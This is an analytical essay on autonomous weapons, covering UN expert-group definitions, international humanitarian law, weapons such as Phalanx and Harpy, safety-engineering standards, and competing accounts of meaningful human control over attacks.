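# Safe-by-design autonomous weapons: human control, limits on area and time, and enforcement of rules during an attack

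## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern attacks

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Armed forces have had such weapons in service for more than forty years, mostly for use against missiles, aircraft, submarines and radars. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, whatever its shape or computing method. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot makes every choice about targets and force, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out.

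For most of their history, autonomous weapons were used in places with few civilians. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a trend towards looser constraints on where, and against what, armed forces may use them. One response is to build limits into the weapon so that it stays within its users' intentions. How much such limits can achieve depends on how an attack unfolds and on what the law requires of the people responsible for it.

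### A definition by function

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is drafting the text. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally characterises such a system as one or more weapons combined with other technology, able to perform three tasks (identifying, selecting and engaging a target) while no human operator intervenes in them. The word "lethal" narrows this very little, since a system still counts when its users employ it only to injure people or wreck objects.

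The group later reworked the draft and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is still unclear whether the result will ever bind states.

Under the December draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. For each autonomous weapon, a person chooses a target profile, which is a sensor description such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that experts generally assume these weapons do not define their own target sets. If choosing the profile counted as intervention, hardly any weapon would meet the definition, even though the machine still selects which object matching the profile to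 hit.

Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record an understanding of the harder cases, which the United Nations preserves in an automatic transcript. Under this understanding, a system that itself determines what to attack within a class of objects still falls within the characterisation. He distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets", for example a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified.

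The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, glides to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to pick a vehicle and attack it. The US Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But no person chose the individual vehicles. At the last session of the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts, Bangladesh objected to this kind of gap and asked for the words "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined every target in the group (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

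Sari traces much of the confusion to the verb "select", which may cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's choice of an object, or only the latter. He argues that a definition should focus on how the operator and system divide the work. This seems right, since two weapons with the same label can divide it very differently.

### From detection to effect

An engagement is one attack on one target, from the choice of the target to the weapon's effect. It is part of a longer series of actions that soldiers call the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain.

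Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for tanks. The drone's infrared camera first detects a warm object against cooler ground. Software then tries to identify the object by comparing its outline and heat pattern with a stored target profile. If three objects match, the software or a person has to select one. The drone engages the target by releasing a missile or flying into it. The last step is assessment, which means checking whether the tank still works and whether a second shot is worthwhile.

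People identify targets badly too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. Such human error is the main humanitarian argument for automating identification, but the analysis does not show how well a machine would do in the same conditions.

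Three phrases describe where a person stands in the sequence. With a human "in the loop", the system performs a task and then waits for a person to act. In the valley, the drone detects the warm object and proposes "tank". The operator then looks at the image, confirms or rejects the identification, selects the vehicle and orders the shot. The operator may also judge the damage. The drone is not operating as an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes in the tasks that the definition lists.

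With a human "on the loop", the system carries out all five steps by itself while the operator watches and can stop the attack. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes like this for raids too large for a crew to handle target by target, and both can quickly return to human control. The phrase therefore describes how a system is being used at a given moment, because the same equipment can switch modes within minutes.

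A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation or nobody is watching. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored to the ocean floor and used sonar to detect submarines. When it identified a hostile one, it released a torpedo without further human oversight. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because the mine did not target surface ships, no civilian objects moved at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A weapon can therefore be fairly safe with little human supervision if its surroundings contain almost nothing it could wrongly hit.

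Control of an autonomous weapon is divided between a commander and an operator. The commander authorises its use and sets the mission parameters, which are the permitted target types, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The operator activates the weapon, watches it where a communications link exists, and can stop it where the design allows. In the valley example, the commander decides that the drone may attack up to two tanks, north of the river, before noon. The operator launches it and follows the video. In a small unit one person may do both jobs, but they are still separate jobs. A commander may set sensible parameters for a weapon that the operator cannot stop, or careless ones for a weapon that the operator watches closely.

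### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. It places none on machines, as the expert group stated in its December draft. Three IHL rules matter most for attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, so a drone crew may strike a tank but not the ambulance behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander may not flatten an inhabited apartment block to destroy one parked army lorry. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. If an ammunition store beside a market will still be there at night, the commander waits until the market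 has closed.

A target profile covers only part of what these rules require. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a military objective by use while it carries troops. The law protects it again once it returns to purely civilian service, but its shape, heat and engine noise have not changed, so a sensor that matched it before will still match it. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their legal status is much less likely to change between launch and strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives of that type.

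The timing of target verification causes a further difficulty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A person who has picked out one particular tank can do this before launch, but a person who has picked only the category "tank" does not yet have a particular object to verify. As Sari reads the ICRC's position, the operator must still complete the duty before launch. Sari disagrees because he thinks the duty applies to the actual object under attack and continues until someone or something has identified that object, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. The same problem affects proportionality, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after establishing that the target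 is a military one.

Lawyers also disagree about whether humans must make these judgements. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two readings of IHL. One is that IHL regulates effects, so a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The other is that IHL also requires human evaluation and judgement. They find no general answer in the existing rules on what type and degree of human involvement is required.

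Long before any attack, a state should conduct a weapons review, a legal check of whether the weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of the same Protocol requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For autonomous weapons, the expert group's December draft also calls for a review of modifications that significantly change how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. The duty varies between states. Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, told the group in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The three rules above still apply in full after a favourable review, because a commander can use an approved weapon unlawfully.

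### Phalanx and Harpy

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy developed it and put it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The ship's commander judges whether the threat justifies automatic fire, and an operator switches the automatic mode on and off. In this mode, the gun searches the sky, detects an object, evaluates whether it is a threat, tracks it, opens fire and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The crew does not know in advance which missile the gun will engage, but they know that any engagement will take place close to their own ship and while the mode is on, and they can check the surrounding air and sea before they switch it on.

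Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case a radar that is transmitting. People decide which radar types to load into its library, which area it will search and whether to launch it. When its seeker detects a signal that matches the library, Harpy dives at the source and explodes. An air-defence crew can often defeat an ordinary radar-seeking missile by switching the radar off, but this may only delay Harpy's attack, because it can keep circling until the signal returns or its fuel runs low.

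Sari lists both weapons as automated systems, and they do function alike, but they are quite different for the person in charge. Harpy's launch crew may be far from the place of attack, and the munition itself determines when it strikes. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so the target profile works fairly well for distinction. It doesn't help with proportionality, because a seeker that detects radio emissions cannot detect families who may have taken shelter beside the antenna since the launch.

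### Which target, when and where

The uncertainty grows with time, and sometimes one can calculate how fast. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800. Doubling the time quadruples the area and, in busy waters, roughly quadruples the number of other ships the missile might meet.

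The American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and destroy any object that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Department of Defense never fielded it because the department's leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander and operator did not mean to attack.

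Boulanin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the attack is triggered. A person using a rifle or a guided bomb triggers the attack against a chosen target, whereas an autonomous weapon's attack is triggered partly by its surroundings. The human decision comes earlier and rests on assumptions about what the weapon will find. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland's delegate told the expert group that the operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. At launch, the commander and operator can know the target profile, the area boundary and the time limit without knowing which object the weapon will strike, when it will strike, or who will be nearby.

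## What "safe by design" means for a weapon

A safe weapon is one that harms only what its users intend to harm. It is safe by design to the extent that its construction, more than its users' care, keeps it that way. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that military engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No working weapon could meet that definition. Under the standard, engineers try to prevent "mishaps", which are events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. It would be a mishap if the drone in the valley attacked a tractor or exploded while its crew was loading it, but not if it destroyed an enemy tank.

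This makes safety depend on intentions, which leaves a gap. If the commander orders the strike knowing that the missile will probably kill two farmers standing near the tank, it is debatable whether their deaths count as a mishap. In September 2023 the department amended the standard to add a definition of civilian harm, which covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations whether or not anyone intended them. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the plan behind the amendment called for features such as a way to abort after launch and an explosive force that the user can turn down. But the amendment itself mainly added civilian harm to the standard's stated aims and to a list of examples of requirements that a weapons programme should identify.

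### Safe, reliable, predictable and lawful

A reliable weapon does what its users want when they want it. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) explains that fuze engineers calculate reliability and safety separately, as the probability that a munition works as intended and the probability that it goes off when it should not. A missile that never leaves its launcher is safe but useless. A drone can be reliable but unsafe if it destroys every tank it meets and sometimes destroys a bulldozer as well.

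A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee how it will behave in the conditions where they use it. A pressure mine is very predictable, because it explodes under anything heavy enough, but it will destroy a school bus as readily as an army lorry. A search drone may take a route nobody can forecast and still be safe if it flies over an empty firing range without enough fuel to leave.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on people's conduct as well as on the weapon. A commander who orders a missile strike on a working hospital commits a crime even if the missile is safe, reliable and predictable and hits exactly where it was aimed. IHL requires commanders to take feasible precautions, so if a missile with a broken fin crashes into a farmhouse, that is a safety failure but not necessarily a breach of IHL if the commander took those precautions.

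Predictability still matters to lawfulness. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that soldiers can limit a weapon's effects, as IHL requires, only if they can reasonably predict how it will function. She thinks all autonomous weapons raise some concern about predictability.

### The order of precedence

MIL-STD-882E ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard, from most to least effective. One hazard is that the drone in the valley could attack a civilian vehicle.

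The best option is to choose a design that eliminates the hazard. The army could replace the drone's infrared seeker with one that homes only on military radar transmissions. A tractor transmits nothing, so the seeker could never select it, although a tractor parked beside a radar would still be in danger. The Department of Defense reserves the probability level "eliminated" for mishaps that cannot occur. Doctrine, training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

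If the army needs to attack tanks that are not transmitting, it cannot use that option. Engineers should then alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe. They might fit a smaller warhead, add a second sensor that must agree with the first, or shrink the fuel tank so that the drone cannot reach the nearest town.

Engineered features and devices come next, and they interrupt a mishap that is already developing. For the drone, these could include a geofence (a stored boundary outside which it must not attack) or a runtime monitor that checks each proposed attack against stated rules.

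Warning devices rank fourth. The drone could alert its operator when dust obscures the camera or when a new vehicle enters the area. An alert helps only if the operator receives it, understands it and has time to act.

Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. A unit might have a standing order to check the road for civilian traffic before launch, and a course on how the seeker misidentifies tractors as tanks. The department advises programmes not to rely on such measures alone where a mishap could kill someone.

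Diplomats usually treat human control as the main safeguard, but human supervision comes low in this ranking because an operator who watches a screen and presses a stop button is combining a warning device with a procedure. The ranking is about preventing accidents and doesn't address who should judge whether an attack is proportionate, so it doesn't show that human control is unimportant. But it is a strong argument against a design whose only protection is an attentive operator.

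The ranking also allows compromise. Engineers have to reduce each risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Halving a drone's fuel, for example, reduces its performance because it will find fewer tanks. Someone with the right authority then has to accept the remaining risk. The officials who declined to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System made a judgement of this kind.

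The department does not think engineers can estimate software's failure rate as they would for a valve or a switch, so they grade software by the worst harm it could cause and by how much control it has. The highest category of control, "autonomous", is for software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing can safely intervene before a mishap. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to act. If a failure could kill someone, both categories require the strictest checks, even when an operator would have time to intervene. These checks are an analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety tests.

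A programme can still skip some of this work, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing checks or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The standard also had no guidance on AI or machine learning when Green briefed defence engineers in 2023, although a revision was under way.

### The fuze as a precedent

Weapons engineers faced a similar problem long before they used software. A fuze sets off a munition's warhead, but it must also keep the warhead from exploding in storage, in transport, in the gun barrel or close to the crew. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly had one safety mechanism, and Redington describes their warheads as prone to exploding unintentionally. By the Second World War, designers had to make arming depend on two independent physical conditions. In a typical artillery shell,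 the acceleration of firing releases one lock, and the spin from the rifled barrel releases another. Dropping the shell might release the first lock, but the shell stays unarmed because it isn't spinning thousands of times a minute.

Suppose each lock fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, the most the US fuze standard allows for arming before launch. The multiplication is valid only if nothing defeats both locks at once. If one shell in 10,000 goes through a fire that melts them both, the true figure is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the calculated one. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, calls this a common cause failure. He was previewing the edition of the fuze standard that the department issued in 2017, which requires designers to minimise such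 failures and isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other processes.

Autonomous weapons could use the same separation, so that the component that permits an attack does not depend on the software that recognises targets. Their designers could also adopt fuze engineers' pessimism about software. Redington describes how analysts can assign a software-controlled trigger a failure probability of 100% and then check whether the rest of the design still meets the limit. For the drone, analysts would assume that its recognition software will label everything a tank. If the drone can reach only an empty valley, the army wastes some missiles. If it can reach the town, only the software protects the town, and the analysis has assumed that the software is wrong.

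The comparison is limited because the restrictions on early arming protect the people who handle and launch the munition, and stop applying once it is a safe distance away. After that, the fuze will set off the warhead whether it is beside a bus or a tank. A launch also has a physical signature that hardly anything else produces, but no comparable signature distinguishes a bus full of troops from one full of commuters.

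### Compliance by design

Gerald Mako applies the idea of building safety in early to legal compliance. In *Compliance by Design I* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, he uses "compliance by design" to mean incorporating legal obligations from the earliest stages of development. Lawyers review the weapon before it enters service, and engineers translate the rules of IHL into technical safeguards such as geofences and abort mechanisms. Developers also keep records so that reviewers can see how legal concerns influenced the design.

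Some rules are much easier to translate than others. "Do not attack south of the river" can be written as a set of coordinates. The proportionality rule is harder to translate because the advantage of destroying a particular tank depends on how the battle is going that day.

Mako's main examples are Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind, two software packages for uncrewed American combat aircraft. He writes that in both, the AI proposes actions but does not independently authorise lethal force. He calls this "human-on-the-loop", but in the usual terms the human is in the loop, so neither package is operating as an autonomous weapon. In February 2026 one aircraft switched between the two packages in flight and completed the same mission points under both. Mako considers this a concrete demonstration of how developers can build in features that support compliance. The flight is good evidence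 that the packages are interchangeable, but very indirect evidence that either could help a commander tell a military bus from a civilian one.

He acknowledges that operators may still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and that outsiders may find it hard to validate proprietary algorithms or inspect them during a legal review. Fuze review boards have a stricter rule, described in Redington's slides as "no secret sauce", that members need to understand in detail how each fuze works.

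Control over a weapon can be built in beforehand or exercised by a person during the attack. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found both approaches in the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons. Legal review, testing and training before the weapon is used provide what they call "control by design". "Finger on the button" control is the operator's power to stop an engagement.

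Safe design and human control depend on each other. The button works only if designers have provided a communications link, a clear display and enough time. Mako accepts that human control matters, but he thinks it cannot fully compensate for a design that makes distinction and proportionality difficult to apply. Human control is still needed because limits fixed in advance reflect what people knew at the time, and an operator may learn something new during the attack.

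The 2012 directive guaranteed neither kind of control. Officials could ask for a waiver of the requirements for testing and operator control in cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define. They could not waive the legal review. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that the review was in effect the only binding requirement at the design stage, even though reviewers rely heavily on test results to do it properly.

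### Evidence for a safety claim

Developers need evidence to claim that a weapon is safe, and most of it comes from simulation and field trials. Mako describes the usual methods. Engineers run the flight software in a simulated world, connect real hardware to the simulation, and later fly real aircraft in exercises that include simulated elements. A simulator can run a huge number of attacks that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage in the field. But if its designers gave every tractor the wrong heat pattern, every run will repeat that error.

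Field trials avoid that problem, but nobody can run very many of them. Suppose the drone completes a series of independent trials without a single unintended engagement. If p is the chance of an unintended engagement in one trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately p = 3/n.

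After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, roughly one test programme in twenty would still produce 300 clean trials by luck. About ten unintended engagements in 1,000 would therefore be consistent with the test results. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean trials, and matching the fuze limit of one in a million would take three million. Fuze engineers reach their figure mainly by multiplying the failure rates of independent locks, which they can estimate for physical parts. No equally good method exists for target-recognition software.

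The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If testers divide 300 trials evenly among ten settings, such as snow, forest and city streets, each setting gets 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. If they fly all 300 over one desert range, past the same six vehicles, the trials are hardly independent and are very weak evidence about performance in a wet forest. An enemy who discovers what confuses the seeker will also try to make that condition common. And if developers change the recognition software afterwards, they may have to run the trials again, which is a particular problem for weapons whose behaviour is learned.

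Testing each component separately doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to validating "agentic" AI, software that plans and acts over many steps. They argue that its failures often arise from how the parts work together, and that its behaviour can drift over a long period. Behaviour over time was the least studied area, with only 14 papers. Their case studies are civilian, and a munition like Harpy is far simpler than the systems they discuss, but weapons can also fail because of how their parts work together. If the seeker correctly recognises a tank but the navigation unit is wrong by 200 metres, the weapon can attack on the wrong side of a river.

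Engineers in many safety-critical industries bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the drone, the main claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 engagements will be unintended when the drone hunts tanks in this valley before noon. That claim depends on narrower claims that the seeker rejects civilian vehicles, the drone stays north of the river, and the abort command works. Each needs its own evidence, such as field trials for the seeker and jamming tests for the navigation unit.

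A good safety case also states its assumptions, for instance that there are no bulldozers in the valley. If a construction company moves in the day before the attack, the main claim loses its support, even though every test result is still correct. Redington likewise concludes that the safety of fuzes depends on the quality of the assumptions in the analysis. The commander therefore needs to know the safety case's assumptions, and someone has to check them shortly before launch.

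### Can designers foresee a war?

Critics can object that built-in limits work only in situations that designers foresaw, while war regularly produces situations nobody foresaw, partly because the enemy creates them on purpose. On this view, the limits will fail in some of the situations where people most need them, so control has to rest with someone who can judge the circumstances at the time. Defina similarly writes that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use.

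Engineers' experience supports the premise about surprises. Redington, drawing on 40 years of work, warns that safety-critical systems fail in new ways despite rigorous analysis, testing and review. He cites, for example, a Space Shuttle flight that NASA cut short in 1997, and traces the chain of failures to a technician who had not followed instructions to cut some strings with scissors.

But some limits also work in situations that nobody foresaw. A drone with too little fuel to reach the town cannot attack it, whether the fault comes from jamming, a software error or something no engineer has imagined. A fuze lock likewise works no matter why the soldier dropped the shell. These limits restrict what the weapon can do without requiring it to recognise what is happening. The objection that limits work only in foreseen situations is much stronger against those that do depend on recognition,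 such as a target profile meant to exclude civilian buses.

A person at the point of use won't necessarily do better, either. The operator may be far away, with poor information and a few seconds to decide, while the designers had time to think. Defina herself recommends combining controls on the weapon, on its environment and on how people interact with it. The controls on the weapon include limits on targets, area and time, most of which someone has to set before launch. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on design alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for physical limits.

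### Does the label make the weapon acceptable?

Another worry is that the phrase "safe by design" helps to legitimise weapons that people would otherwise reject, and may weaken support for banning them. In engineering, "safe" covers only unintended harm. It leaves open whether the intended harm is lawful and whether a machine should select human targets at all. The argument is that legislators, buyers and the public tend to hear the word as "acceptable", and that governments and manufacturers gain from this confusion because a reassuring label makes a weapon easier to fund, export and use.

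As Defina sets it out, part of the ethical case against autonomous weapons is that people should retain agency in decisions about life and death, out of respect for the dignity of those affected. A weapon that was safe in the sense that it never hit the wrong target would not meet that concern. Mako's treatment of the February 2026 flight also shows how easily a technical success can start to count as progress on legal compliance.

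It would take research to show how much the label changes people's minds, but the comparison with fuzes suggests that the effect is not inevitable. Review boards have approved fuzes for decades, and few people would take an approved fuze as proof that a bombing was justified. One difference is that a fuze board makes a narrow claim about a component, whereas "safe by design" seems to describe the whole weapon. Developers could narrow the phrase by stating which mishap they mean, under what conditions, and on what evidence. For example, they could say that a drone attacked no civilian vehicles in 300 daytime trials on a desert range, which would be much more informative than "safe by design", though much less reassuring.

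Defenders of the approach can also reply that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, and that a Harpy with a good abort function is better than one without. This is a strong argument for the abort function, but engineers can add one without calling the weapon safe. Someone who believes that no machine should select a person as a target can, without contradiction, support every safety measure in this section and still want the weapon banned.

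## What control by a commander and an operator means

A person controls an attack by an autonomous weapon to the extent that they understand the weapon and its surroundings, have authority over its use, can affect what it does, and are accountable for the result. Someone may have one of these without the others. For example, a general can have full authority over a weapon she doesn't understand.

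Suppose a commander approves a six-hour search for mobile missile launchers. An uncrewed aircraft with four small missiles will patrol a 20-by-20-kilometre plateau, compare each large vehicle it detects with a target profile, and fire at those that match. A road and two villages lie inside the area. The commander's staff expect the enemy to jam radio signals, so the aircraft flies without a link, and nobody can watch or stop it until it lands.

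### Who controls what, and when

Before launch, the commander needs to know how often the aircraft mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, in what weather engineers tested it, and how much traffic uses the road. She doesn't have to read code for this. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* compares this to ordering an air strike without studying the physics of bombs. An operator needs current information, such as where the weapon is, what its sensors have detected, and whether anything has changed since the planning.

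The operator can authorise adjustments that keep the weapon within the commander's intent, but he can't normally add a type of target or enlarge the area she has set.

The commander can prevent many mistakes by redrawing the boundary to leave out the villages, while the operator has to catch mistakes one by one. Just Security describes the operator's functions as guiding, observing and terminating. It calls him the final safeguard but in some ways the person with the least control, partly because fatigue and automation bias can reduce his intervention to a formality. Developers also have some control, since they choose the training data and design the operator's screen.

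Responsibility comes afterwards, and it should match what each person knew and could do. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, lists the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on the decision. She uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-meaning soldier who takes the blame for a failure although his diminished role left him with little awareness or influence. The operator would be a cooked apple if he were held responsible for a misidentification in the fifth hour of the search. He can check before take-off that the aircraft has the right coordinates and target profile, but after that he has no more control than a bystander. Any control over the later strikes has to come from decisions people made before the launch.

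### Three formulas

Diplomats and officials have mostly used three short phrases to debate human control. The British advocacy group Article 36 made one of these, "meaningful human control", central to the debate in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks, according to a report by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics.

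The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. People must have enough knowledge, authority and power to intervene for the attack to count as theirs. How much is enough remains open. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini think this "constructive ambiguity" helped the phrase to spread, because governments could support it without agreeing on its content. China complained to the expert group in 2018 that such concepts were rather general and needed clarifying.

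The US Department of Defense used different wording in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Designers must allow both the commander and the operator to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement without being able to intervene, so a commander might meet this requirement by thinking carefully before the launch. The directive also refers to "the use of force" in general, whereas Article 36 referred to individual attacks. "Appropriate levels" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon and the situation, but the phrase doesn't specify how to decide what is appropriate.

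The GGE on LAWS combined judgement and control in its December 2025 draft. Under part III, paragraph 6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Under paragraph 7A, states should ensure that the weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, that people give due regard to ethical considerations, and that a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

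This adds a task to the formula, because somebody has to make a legal assessment that covers what the machine will select. But paragraph 7A doesn't fix when. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had earlier asked delegations whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. The commander of the six-hour search could therefore argue that her assessment at take-off was enough, and an opponent could answer that in this context it was not.

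Campaigners broadly welcomed the formula. Article 36 (2025), commenting on a previous version, called the link between legal compliance and human control and judgement central to the text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) is more critical of the December draft. It calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and for the return of a deleted clause under which a weapon's effects had to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The deletion weakens the requirement to understand a weapon's effects but doesn't remove it, since under paragraph 7B the people responsible should still be able to anticipate and control those effects.

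In September 2026 delegates argued about the chair's proposal to change the word order to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older order could suggest ongoing human control over the system while it operates. The United Kingdom's delegate said that human mechanisms are only one of the forms of control that compliance may require, and that human judgement is the critical part. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. If "human" applies only to judgement, a state can count a geofence as control, provided that a person made the judgement behind it.

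In its statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to link "human" to both "control" and "judgment". The chair later told the review conference's preparatory committee that the final report contains a requirement of control and human judgment, which suggests that the new word order was kept. None of the three formulas is a treaty rule. In November 2026 states agreed to work for two more years on an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

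### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action, in the sense that matters for blame, when it results from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child has this kind of control even if the road is empty and she never brakes.

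Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to whole systems of people and machines and set two necessary conditions. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this condition would not attack if the facts changed so that there was no longer good reason to.

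Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires an operator to steer the weapon. An autonomous weapon could satisfy tracking without any supervision if its surroundings never gave its users a reason to hold fire. Steering also does not guarantee tracking. If an operator steers a missile by a frozen video image and hits a bus that drove into view after the image froze, the result does not follow his reasons.

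On the plateau, by contrast, the commander has good reason to attack a launcher in open country but to hold fire when the same launcher stands beside a village clinic. The aircraft reacts to the vehicle's shape and heat, so it fires in both cases, and tracking fails. She could fix this failure by excluding the villages, but a school bus may pass a launcher anywhere along the road. The target profile and her reasons would lead to the same shots only if she could rule out every such case. On this theory, the missing radio link matters because the aircraft cannot detect what she would care about, and would matter much less over an uninhabited salt flat.

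The tracing condition is probably met if the commander received an honest briefing and understood that she would answer for the strikes. She does not meet it if the manufacturer inflated the test results and she could not have found out. An engineer who knew the true results might still meet it, since the condition requires only one suitable person. This seems too lenient, because the search would then count as traceable even though the person who authorised it was badly mistaken about what she was authorising.

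Tracking has a different weakness: it is hard to measure. No weapon or soldier responds to every moral reason, so someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and how often a system may miss them. The theory is most useful for finding failures. A planner can ask what the commander would want to know at the moment of firing, and whether anything in the system would react to it.

### Three functions and five levels

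Amoroso and Tamburrini work out what a person would have to do to answer the main objections to autonomous weapons. Because the weapons may break the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, a human must act as a fail-safe and prevent unlawful attacks. They stress that machine-learned systems make strange mistakes that a human would easily notice. Researchers have got image-recognition software to classify a plastic turtle as a rifle.

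Human control must also ensure that someone can be held accountable for an attack. Suppose the aircraft destroys a bus full of children. The commander can say she could not have foreseen it, the programmers can say they wrote only part of the software, and the reviewers can say they could not test every situation. A criminal court would have to find that a particular person acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it might not be able to. A person who approved the strike with the bus visible on the screen would have a much weaker excuse.

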